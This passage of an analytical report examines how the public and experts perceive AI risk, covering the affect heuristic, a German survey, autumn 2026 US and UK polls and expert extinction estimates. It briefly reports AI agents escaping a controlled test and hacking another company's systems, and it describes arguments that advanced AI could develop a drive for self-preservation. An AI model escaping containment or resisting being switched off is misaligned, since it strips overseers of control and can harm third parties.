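| Low benefit | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held. The one in the last row may have failed because of the texts, since the paragraph on natural gas explained that gas can't power lights or refrigerator motors, which is unlikely to upset anyone. Efendic and colleagues also suggest that people may know that useless technologies are rarely very dangerous. Neither experiment included a group that read something irrelevant, so it is difficult to tell whether the texts had no effect or caused a small rise that was hidden by a general tendency to give lower ratings the second time.

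The replication leaves little doubt that information about a technology's risks or benefits can change judgments of the other. Efendic and colleagues stress that it doesn't show that feelings cause the change, because neither they nor the original researchers measured how people felt about the technologies. Perhaps many respondents just take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". The results are also consistent with the idea of net riskiness. If people subtract benefits when they rate risk, learning that a technology has high benefits should lower their risk rating, which is what happened.

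Other studies come closer to testing feelings directly. Efendic and colleagues cite one in which photographs of flooded houses raised perceived risk, and another in which a bad mood strengthened the inverse relationship. In their own US sample, however, the relationship was slightly stronger among people in a more pleasant mood. They also cite a 2019 study that found no inverse relationship.

### What Germans and AI experts thought of 71 scenarios

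The most detailed data on AI come from a German survey that compared about 1,100 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. The results appeared in a preprint, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), and the peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, was published in *AI & Society* in April 2026. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) summarises the journal version and dates the data to early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. The detailed figures below are from the preprint.

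The researchers wrote 71 short scenarios about what AI might do or become within ten years, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each participant rated a random 15 of them for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value, meaning how positive or negative the scenario seemed. The researchers converted the six-point scales to run from −100% to +100%:

| Average rating | Public | Experts |
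|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 12.7% | 25.2% |
| Risk | 34.7% | 19.3% |
| Benefit | −5.2% | 15.3% |
| Overall value | −19.7% | −4.0% |

These percentages are positions on a scale whose midpoint is zero, so 12.7% doesn't mean a one-in-eight chance. They also depend on which scenarios were listed. Both groups would have looked more optimistic if the list had included fewer disasters, so the differences between the groups are more informative than the levels.

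The public and the experts ranked the 71 scenarios in a similar order. Their average ratings correlated at 0.86 for value and 0.73 for likelihood. Both groups liked the idea of AI making medical diagnoses and saw danger in criminal use. They differed most over the extremes. Compared with the public, the experts thought AI was much less likely to destroy humanity or escape human control, and more likely to improve health. They also felt better about AI making decisions on medical treatment.

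Among the public, people who gave AI higher average risk ratings tended to give it lower benefit ratings, with a correlation of −0.64. Among experts, the correlation was weaker, at −0.30. These correlations show how people differ from one another, because the confidence intervals match the number of people, although a caption in the preprint describes them as correlations across topics. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a companion paper on the public's answers, reports that the scenarios people rated as riskier also seemed less useful to them, with a correlation of −0.52 across the 71 scenarios.

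### Different ratings or different weights?

The gap in overall value could arise in two ways. Experts may see less risk and more benefit in AI, or they may care less about the risks they see. Brauner and colleagues fitted a regression for each group that predicts a person's overall value rating from their risk and benefit ratings. With the scales running from −1 to +1, the results were:

- Public: value = −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit
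- Experts: value = −0.101 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

Benefit counts about 3.2 times as much as risk for the experts and 1.9 times as much for the public. The preprint's abstract describes this as a difference in how the groups weigh risks and benefits, and readers could easily conclude that experts are more positive about AI because they discount its risks.

Swapping the ratings and formulas between the groups tests this. The following table is calculated from the preprint's figures and is not a result that Brauner and colleagues report. Anyone who cites it should rerun the calculation with the coefficients in the journal version.

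| | With the public's ratings | With the experts' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Public's formula | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Experts' formula | −0.20 | −0.04 |

The top left and bottom right cells match the value ratings the groups gave. The top right cell puts the experts' average ratings (0.193 for risk and 0.153 for benefit) into the public's formula, which gives −0.036 − 0.361 × 0.193 + 0.703 × 0.153 = 0.002. If the public saw as little risk and as much benefit as the experts do, it would value the scenarios slightly more than the experts do. Applying the experts' formula to the public's own ratings leaves the public's value rating unchanged.

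The gap in overall value therefore comes from the different ratings, mostly the benefit ratings. Under the public's formula, adopting the experts' lower risk rating raises the overall value the public assigns to AI by 0.06, and adopting their higher benefit rating raises it by 0.14. A campaign that only persuaded the public to share the experts' view of AI's risks would close about a third of the gap.

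However, each formula also includes a constant, the predicted value when risk and benefit are both at the midpoint, and the experts' constant is lower. If the public's formula used the experts' two weights but kept its own constant, the predicted value would rise from −0.20 to −0.14. The experts' lower constant cancels this rise. So the weights do make some difference, but something else in the experts' answers offsets it. That might be a concern the risk question didn't capture, or an effect of the wording, since the public answered in German and the experts in English.

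The calculation is also based on the assumption that people judge risk and benefit first and then combine them into an overall value. According to the affect heuristic, people start with an overall feeling about AI and judge its risks and benefits from that. If this is right, ratings differ largely because feelings about AI differ, and the calculation can't show where those feelings come from.

The reported correlations allow a rough test of the two orders. If a single feeling produces both the risk rating and the benefit rating, and the value question measures that feeling, then the correlation between risk and benefit should equal the product of their separate correlations with value. For the public, that product is −0.749 × 0.869 = −0.65, and the reported correlation is −0.64. For the experts, it is −0.418 × 0.712 = −0.30, which matches the reported correlation. The affect heuristic predicts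 this close agreement, which would be something of a coincidence if people based their overall value rating on separate judgments of risk and benefit. But the same agreement would appear if people judged the risk first, based their overall opinion on that, and then chose a benefit rating to match.

The test gives a different result for the averages of the 71 scenarios in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, where the product is −0.72 but the reported correlation is only −0.52. A single good or bad feeling therefore explains differences between Germans in perceived AI risk better than it explains differences between scenarios. People evidently saw some scenarios as both risky and useful.

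### What a negative correlation doesn't prove

A correlation of −0.64 could arise even if feelings don't influence judgments of risk. For each scenario, participants answered one question about risk and one about benefit, on the same kind of scale, and half of the public participants finished the survey in under ten minutes. Under these conditions, some people will form one impression and tick the good side or the bad side of every scale. Psychologists call this a halo effect. It resembles the affect heuristic but may influence only how people fill in questionnaires. Someone who ticks "risky" because they dislike a scenario might still give a sober answer if asked how many people it would harm.

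The content of the scenarios can also produce the correlation. Several scenarios name a good or bad outcome, so high risk goes with low benefit almost by definition. For example, an AI that destroys humanity is very risky and has no obvious benefit, and people can see this without relying on their feelings. The argument that real risks and benefits should rise together doesn't apply here. It assumes that societies have banned activities that are both dangerous and useless, whereas a list of things that AI might do still includes dangerous and useless futures.

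People's average ratings also depend partly on chance, because each person rated a different 15 of the 71 scenarios. Those who happened to get more disaster scenarios would give higher risk ratings and lower benefit ratings on average, even if everyone felt the same about AI. A statistical model that separates differences between people from differences between scenarios would remove this effect.

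The correlation is weaker among the experts than among the public, and the difference is too large to be sampling error, since the confidence interval runs from −0.45 to −0.12 for the experts and from −0.67 to −0.60 for the public. The experts may rely less on their feelings, but people who choose a career in AI also probably differ less in how much they like it. When a feeling varies less within a group, it correlates more weakly with people's judgments, even if everyone relies on it just as much.

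The experts were also a convenience sample. Brauner and colleagues contacted about 450 people through their own networks and addresses in journals and conference papers, and asked them to pass the survey on. Of the 119 whose answers they kept, 77 were from Germany, 93 were men, and 11 described their knowledge of AI as basic. Their median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public. Any of these differences might affect how people answer, and the comparison doesn't adjust for them.

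The inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit is also not universal for AI. In *LLMs for health* (2026), a study of health chatbots, participants rated both the benefits and the risks as fairly high, and the regressions imply that the two ratings were almost unrelated. Each extra point of perceived risk lowered people's intention to use a chatbot by 0.14 before controlling for perceived benefit and by 0.16 after. If the two ratings had been as closely linked as they were among the German public, the drop before controlling for benefit would have been about 0.55, because people who saw more risk would also have seen much less benefit. People may find it easier to separate risk from benefit when judging a specific product than when judging the future of AI.

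### An experiment that would settle it

A proper test must give people information about only the risks or only the benefits of AI and also measure their feelings. No published experiment appears to have done both. The Oregon experiment is the obvious model for such a test. Its paragraphs on nuclear power are in the paper's appendix, and Slovic, Finucane and Alhakami (2009), in *Affect, Reason, and Decision Making*, archived the data.

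The texts need more care for AI than they did for natural gas. A diagnostic program that makes fewer mistakes is both safer and more useful, so a reader who rates its benefits higher after learning that it rarely errs is reasoning correctly. Each text should cover a risk from which readers can infer nothing about the benefit. For the diagnostic program, the risk could be that hackers steal patient records, and the benefit could be that doctors find tumours earlier. AI's environmental effects might also be a suitable topic. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran a preregistered experiment on how the public interprets two views of AI, as a help to sustainability and as a heavy user of energy. Whatever the topic, researchers should first check with a separate group that readers see no connection between the risk and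 the benefit.

Participants would rate risk, benefit and their overall feeling, read one of the four kinds of text, and then rate all three again. A control group would read something unrelated, to show how much ratings change on their own. Another group would get no information about AI but would watch a pleasant or unpleasant film, which would change only their mood. Giving the program a friendly face and a human name would change beliefs as well as feelings. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) cites evidence that such features increase trust and reduce perceived risk, but it also notes that they make users overestimate a system's competence.

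The survey should also ask for concrete estimates, such as how many records hackers will steal in a year and how many tumours doctors will find earlier. The possible explanations then predict different results:

| Explanation | General ratings of the side not mentioned | Concrete estimates of that side | Effect of the film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings drive both judgments | Change | Change | Changes both |
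| People report net riskiness | Change | No change | None |
| "Risky" just means "bad" | Change | No change | Perhaps a change in general ratings |
| People judge each side separately | No change | No change | None |

The concrete estimates matter most. If people who have read only about tumours then expect fewer stolen records, the change is hard to explain by how they interpret the word "risky". If these estimates change and the measured feeling changes with them, that would be much stronger evidence for the affect heuristic than the German survey could provide. If only the general ratings change, much of what surveys record as perceived risk may be people's overall opinion of AI.

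Experts are harder to recruit than members of the public. Efendic and colleagues calculated that they needed 147 people for each kind of text, and an online panel can supply that many members of the public in a few days. If the 119 experts in the German survey had been divided among four texts, each text would have had about 30, enough to detect a difference between experts and the public only if it was about half a standard deviation or more. Each expert could instead judge several AI applications, with a different kind of text for each, which would provide more information from the same number of people.

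## Polling the public on AI risk

Pollsters ask representative samples a few short questions about AI, without the detailed ratings and control groups of an experiment. In autumn 2026, headline figures from US polls for the share of Americans who were worried or negative about AI ranged from 39% to 73%. The figures differed because the pollsters asked different questions, not because public opinion changed that much from week to week.

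### The autumn 2026 polls

A Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 people, released on 30 September, found that 73% worried AI could threaten humanity's existence, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026). The polling company Ipsos interviewed 1,277 adults online from 17 to 20 September for a poll covered in Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) presents a poll by the agency's joint research centre with NORC, a survey organisation. Two more September polls appear in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

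| Poll | Date in 2026 | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | AI's impact on society | 39% negative, 11% positive |
| Associated Press-NORC | Published 8 October | Speed of AI development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
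| CBS News | Published 18 September | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry |
| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | Seriousness of AI risks | "Very serious": 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents, 29% of Republicans |

Quinnipiac's 73% and Ipsos's 39% are compatible because the polls asked different questions. Quinnipiac asked about a possible future threat and counted everyone who was at least somewhat concerned. Ipsos asked about the impact AI is having now, and half the respondents were unsure or didn't answer. The 39% who called the impact negative were 78% of those who took a side. Quinnipiac also asked about people's day-to-day lives, where 53% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected the opposite, so 61% of those with an opinion expected more harm. Quinnipiac's respondents therefore look more pessimistic about AI's effects than Ipsos's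 if everyone is counted, but less pessimistic if people without an opinion are left out.

The figure 73% also appears twice in the Reuters/Ipsos results, as the share who thought AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm and as the share who put safe development ahead of keeping a lead over other countries. A "73%" quoted from that month is therefore ambiguous unless the question is given.

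Distrust of AI companies is one of the firmer findings. In Quinnipiac's poll, 45% of adults said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% said "not so much", and 3% said they had a lot. A survey by Bentley University and Gallup earlier in the year, reported by Semafor, asked about businesses in general and found that 27% trusted them to use AI responsibly. Despite this distrust, more Americans want to slow AI development than stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News also found a preference for slowing over stopping.

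### How wording changes the answer

Concern doesn't always depend on probability. Of two people who both put the chance of extinction from AI at 1%, one may say "very concerned" because everyone would die, while the other says "not so concerned" because it probably won't happen. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially" also makes it easy to express concern, since respondents only have to take the possibility seriously. Questions about likelihood get lower figures. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

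Newspapers often blur this distinction even when the pollster hasn't. In mid-September, three outlets covered what appears to be a single poll on AI destroying humanity. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) said about two-thirds of respondents warned of a moderate risk. Common Dreams described the result as fear in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), and Landymore (2026), who attributed the poll to Politico, described it as terror in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But people who call a risk moderate may not be terrified of it. A British question from the same month, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), asked whether this was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". That seems to be a question about probability, but one person may call a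 5% chance realistic while another uses the word only for chances above 50%.

Polls also give different impressions depending on whether they ask people to rate an issue or to rank it against others. In the poll that Jain reported, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but left AI out of their top two. Only about 2% thought it likely and included AI, so most of the 6% must have chosen AI for some other reason. Jain's title goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care", because a voter choosing two issues may pick the ones on which the next government can help soonest, such as rent and hospitals.

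A list of answers reminds people of dangers they might not have thought of, while an open question records only what comes to mind. The British statistics office found that 81% of adults named difficulty telling whether news is fake as a negative effect of AI, 77% the use of personal data without consent, and 63% a greater chance of cybercrime (ONS, 2026). It is unlikely that so many people would have named the same three harms without a prompt. The way a list divides up the risks also affects the results. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a poll in which 29% were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24% about blackouts and 21% about job losses. If the pollster had combined the two electricity items, about half the sample might have chosen the combined item. Splitting job losses into "my job" and "other people's jobs"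 might have changed that total as well.

When a poll limits how many answers people can choose, they have to partly rank their concerns. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 US adult citizens could select up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% selected nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. Someone who worried about AI but worried more about those three dangers would have had to leave AI out. Open questions avoid this problem, but people used to have to read and sort thousands of answers. YouGov has started using an AI interviewer, which is cheaper, to ask Britons open questions about AI's impact. But respondents are then telling an AI system what they think of AI, and some might be more polite, or ruder, than they would be to a person.

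Naming a use, or leaving out the word "AI", changes what people picture. In March 2026, 64% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) thought AI would do more harm than good in education, compared with 55% who thought so about their day-to-day lives. In the same month, 41% of Americans told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, in a question that didn't name AI. That question also described a worse outcome than a threat to survival, so the gap between its 41% and Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't measure the effect of the word "AI". To measure that effect, a pollster would have to give each version to half of one sample.

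The answer options can affect a poll's results as much as the question does. When Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51% said the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, leaving only 3% for all other responses. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, few people thought either party had an advantage, which is only possible if respondents can say "neither" or "both". Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 37% of its 3,488 respondents chose the middle answer and 52% were more concerned. Without a middle answer, the share who were more concerned could have been anywhere from 52% to 89%. Pew also rotates the first two options, because some people favour whichever answer they see first.

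None of these choices suits every purpose. A government that wants to know whether people would support a safety law can ask how concerned they are, but a researcher comparing the public's estimate with that of experts needs to ask for a probability. A "don't know" option suits topics that many people have never considered, because an answer made up on the spot looks the same in the results as a settled opinion. But it also lets people who do have a view skip the question to finish the survey sooner.

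### One sample, two headlines

Quinnipiac also asked its 1,202 respondents whether they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. About half (52%) chose humans and 33% chose AI agents, while 2% volunteered that neither would happen and 12% gave no opinion. An editor could therefore use the same poll to print "73% fear for human survival", which would suggest that the public expects machines to take over, or "Most worry more about misuse than about rogue AI", which would suggest that the public thinks that fear is overblown.

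The headlines are compatible because the first question didn't specify who or what would threaten survival. Someone who fears that a terrorist will use AI to design a virus can answer "very concerned" to the first question and "humans" to the second. At least 40% of the sample were concerned about survival but didn't choose autonomous agents as the greater worry, since 73% were concerned and only 33% chose agents. At least 25% were concerned about survival and more worried about human misuse, since 73% and 52% add up to 125%. The real overlap may be much larger, but finding it would require a table that crosses the two questions.

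Both headlines also leave out how strongly people felt. "Fear" is a strong word for the 35% who were somewhat concerned, and an editor could just as accurately have written that 60% of Americans were less than very concerned about AI threatening human survival. The second question asked people to choose between two worries, so those who chose misuse may also have worried about autonomous agents. A fair report would give the 38% and the 35% separately and say that, when asked to choose, more people worried about misuse than about agents acting on their own.

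### The trend through 2025 and 2026

Polls from different firms make a poor time series. In January 2026 a Fox News poll found that 59% thought AI was moving too quickly. In May, YouGov (2026) put the share who thought development was too fast at 71%, and by October the Associated Press-NORC figure was 64%. Plotted as a line, these suggest alarm that peaked in spring and then faded, just as the news was becoming more alarming. It is more likely that the firms' samples and questions differed. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI are rare. The best available evidence is from pollsters who have repeated their own questions:

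| Pollster and answer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April) | 55% (March), 53% (September) |
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in education | 54% (April) | 64% (March) |
| Bentley-Gallup: more harm than good | 31% | Nearly 40% |
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 50% (June) | 52% (June) |
| Reuters/Ipsos: negative impact on society | Not asked | 36% (August), 39% (September) |

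The first row combines the September poll with Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), which gives the March figure and its 11-point rise. The education figures come from the Quinnipiac University Poll's trend tables. Gallup (2026) describes the latest Bentley-Gallup result as a cooling after two years of improving attitudes.

Views of AI clearly worsened between spring 2025 and spring 2026 on the Quinnipiac questions. The evidence that they worsened further in autumn is weaker. The Reuters/Ipsos poll has a margin of error of 3 points. If August's was similar, the margin for the difference between the two months is about 4 points (3 × √2), so the rise from 36% to 39% could be chance. The 39% was the highest reading since Ipsos began asking in March, but the series is only half a year old. Pew's two-point rise over a year is also within sampling error.

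The September polls followed a security incident and several warnings about AI. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test over the summer and hacked into another company's systems. In September a researcher left the AI company Anthropic over concerns that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, put the chance of that happening within ten years above 10%. Leaders of several AI companies called for slower development, and 69% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed news about those calls. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that worry had risen after a week of such warnings.

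### What a sequence of polls can show about cause

The September warnings can't have caused the 11-point rise in concern that Quinnipiac had already recorded in March. They also didn't visibly raise Quinnipiac's measure of expected harm in daily life, which was 55% before the warnings and 53% afterwards. They may have changed beliefs about extinction without changing what people expect from AI at work or at school. To check this, a pollster would need to have asked the same question about extinction shortly before and shortly after the warnings.

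Even then, other things changed at the same time. The United States was in a midterm election campaign in which data centres had become an issue, and companies were still putting AI into offices and classrooms. It wouldn't help much to compare people who followed the warnings with people who didn't, because people who already worry about AI probably read more about it.

A stable total can also hide large, opposite shifts among groups. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that confidence in AI to act in the public interest barely changed between late 2024 and August 2026, remaining at 46%. Over the same period, Democrats' confidence fell from 56% to 44% and Republicans' rose from 45% to 56%.

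Interviewing the same people again is better than drawing a new sample each time, because it shows who changed their mind. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, of whom 1,241 had already taken part in the spring. Weighting the sample to match the population reduced the precision of its estimates to about that of a simple random sample of 790. Repeat interviews can't separate the effect of one event from the effects of everything else that happened between them. To isolate the effect of a warning, researchers need to choose at random who sees it, as in experiments with alarming headlines.

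### Publics in other countries

British answers look much like American ones when the question is similar. When YouGov asked 1,287 UK adults about AI eventually posing a threat to humanity, 75% were concerned, close to the 73% in Quinnipiac's American poll. But 29% of the British sample were very concerned, compared with 38% of the American one. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten people in the UK were worried about AI's economic effects and one in five expected civil unrest.

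People respond more warmly to questions about a familiar product. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025, describing the technology with examples and calling it "AI chatbots" throughout. They found that 77% agreed they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits and 70% agreed they felt worried about the potential risks, so at least 47% must have agreed with both statements. If the survey had asked people to choose between enthusiasm and worry, this group would have had to pick one.

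Enock and Margetts's sample matched the UK population on age, sex and region, but it came from an online research platform, and 93% of participants had used a chatbot. A 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC, which they cite, found that 58% of the public had. Their participants may therefore be more enthusiastic about AI than the public as a whole, and matching on age, sex and region doesn't correct for that.

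GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier surveys, found mixed evidence on whether people are more positive or negative about AI. It also found that most people in North America and Europe didn't expect AI to take their own job in the next few years, although people generally thought AI was more likely to raise unemployment than to lower it. In many countries, the answers to a poll will therefore depend on whether it asks about jobs in general or the respondent's own job.

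### Differences within one public

Americans' concern about AI ending humanity has split along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said that AI was developing too fast. But Rutgers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans favoured strict regulation. In Britain, NatCen (2025) found that people with right-wing views were more likely to think that the benefits of various AI applications outweigh the concerns.

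Earlier research often found that older people were more concerned about AI, but that pattern may be reversing. In 2026, people under 30 were more worried about the pace of AI than people over 60 in the Associated Press-NORC poll, and nearly half of 18- to 29-year-olds in the Bentley-Gallup survey thought AI did more harm than good. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, link young adults' growing concern to jobs. The difference between men and women is more consistent, and men were more positive about chatbots than women in Enock and Margetts's survey.

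Using AI doesn't reliably calm people. In 2023 YouGov found that 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In August 2026, 48% of daily users in the Rutgers survey said they were worried about AI. These figures don't show that using AI makes anyone more afraid of it. Frequent users in 2023 may have been unusually interested in the technology and more likely to have heard the arguments about extinction.

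Group membership is a poor predictor of individual views on AI risk, even when the gap between groups is large. In YouGov's September poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. If the two groups were the same size, party would account for only about 6% of the variance in whether people gave this answer, because opinion was also divided within each party. Similarly, in a regression by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decisions, demographic traits explained 8% of the variance in people's overall concern about AI, and political alignment had no significant effect.

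Researchers can also group people by their answers instead of their age or party. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) did this with nine questions from a Pew survey of 5,255 US adults, using latent class analysis, which looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers. They found four groups, which they named Concerned Pragmatists (42.8%), Extreme Alarm (29.1%), Moderate Skeptics (17.5%) and AI Ambivalent (10.6%). These names are the researchers' labels, not the respondents' descriptions of themselves.

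People in the more concerned groups also saw more serious problems on local roads, such as speeding and drunk driving. Rafe and colleagues take this as support for the theory that worldviews influence how people see many risks at once. If so, part of the concern about AI is about danger in general, and new evidence on AI may not change it much. The pattern could also mean that some people choose the strongest answer on any scale, in which case "very concerned" overstates how worried they are. Pollsters could check for this by including a few hazards that hardly anyone has reason to fear.

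## Surveying experts and comparing them with the public

Pollsters can check a sample of US adults against the census, but there is no census of AI experts, so researchers have to decide who counts as one. That decision can create, remove or reverse a gap with the public. The US public's median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI is about 15%, which is higher than the 5% given by published AI researchers in 2023 but lower than the 25% given by 59 leaders in AI safety in February 2026.

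### Five groups that could pass as "the experts"

| Group | Date | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 published AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment because of AI, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |
| Delphi panel of 272 AI risk experts | September to November 2025 | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 | – | 21.5% |
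| Subject experts in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI this century | About 3% | – |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI this century | Roughly a tenth of the experts' figure | – |

The figures in the first row come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 responded, and 1,321 of those were randomly assigned this version of the extinction question. The respondents know how AI systems work, but Grace and colleagues point out that they have no known skill at forecasting.

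The safety leaders answered the survey before a summit on existential risk. We would expect a high median from this group, because people who consider the danger negligible rarely make a career of preventing it. Their question also didn't mention AI, so an answer of 25% could include the risk of nuclear war. One respondent put the chance of extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

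The Delphi panel consisted of specialists in AI risk and governance who had two years in a relevant job or had made three substantial contributions to the field. Some had nominated themselves. Each person rated only the risks they knew about, so each figure is based on ratings from between 34 and 163 people. Noetel concedes that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues, and that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in. The panel's 21.5% also refers to a much smaller event than extinction, since a loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe.

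Superforecasters seem more skeptical than experts about extinction from AI, but not about smaller disasters. For the 2022 tournament, Noetel cites an estimate of roughly 3% for extinction from AI this century, and Kauk notes that superforecasters and subject experts differed by about a factor of ten, with superforecasters lower. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a smaller AI-driven disaster in 2026, superforecasters gave it a higher probability than experts did (70% against 62%).

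A writer summarizing expert opinion can therefore accurately quote a figure anywhere from well under 1% to 25%. Part of that range comes from differences in the events and dates, but nobody can say how much until the groups answer the same question in the same month.

### Median and mean

The researchers' mean is more than three times their median, which can happen when a few people give very high answers. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is 81 ÷ 5 = 16.2%, and most of it comes from the 60% answer. If that answer were 90%, the mean would rise to 22.2% and the median would stay at 5%.

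The real answers were about as spread out as these, with the middle 90% running from 0% to 70% and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. A reader who sees only the median of 5% knows that half the researchers said 5% or more, but not whether that half mostly said 6% or 60%.

The size of a gap also depends on whether medians or means are compared. The safety leaders' median is five times the researchers' median, but their mean is only about twice as high. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean of 50.5% for the Harvard audience, which is only about three times the researchers' mean, although the audience's median was about ten times theirs.

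The median better describes a typical researcher. The mean is more useful to someone who doesn't know which researchers are right and wants to treat them all as equally credible, because the average of their probabilities is then the one to act on. But a few careless answers of 100% can distort the mean more than the median. A survey can also report how many people exceed some threshold. Between 41% and 51% of the researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, which a reader would not guess from the median of 5% or the mean of 16.2%.

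### Why experts disagree with one another

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts about the beliefs behind their views on risk. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that people overstate catastrophic risks. The other group expects advanced systems to act as agents and develop a drive for self-preservation. Average agreement that we can always turn AIs off, on a five-point scale, was 1.29 among safety researchers, 2.71 among experts in industry and 2.93 among academics.

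The least worried experts also knew the least about AI safety research. Across the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that communication about AI safety should start with concepts like this one.

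That would help if people are calm because they don't know the arguments. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read the safety literature, and a sceptic has little reason to learn the vocabulary of a field they doubt. The safety researchers also knew less than the others about some standard machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could argue that technical knowledge reduces worry. The sample can't settle this because only about 9% of respondents, at most ten people, were safety researchers, and most of them came through a single fellowship programme.

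The two clusters also have some views in common. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Grace and colleagues found similarly mixed views. About two-thirds of their respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

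### Did the 2023 survey presuppose the risk?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined Grace and colleagues' invitation to take part after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them are written from the perspective of people who already fear existential risk. For some questions, respondents had to assume that somebody will eventually build high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Dietterich thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

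This objection applies to one of the survey's main questions, in which respondents had to assume high-level machine intelligence and divide 100% among possible long-run outcomes. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean 9%. The objection doesn't apply to the question that produced the widely reported 5%, because that question includes no such assumption, and someone who thinks that nobody will ever build such machines could have answered zero.

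A broader form of the objection is harder to dismiss. Asking for the probability of extinction suggests that extinction is a serious possibility, and respondents have to supply a number even if they have never thought about it. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complains that the survey doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Grace and colleagues had in fact tried one version that does, because they gave different wordings to different people at random:

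| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
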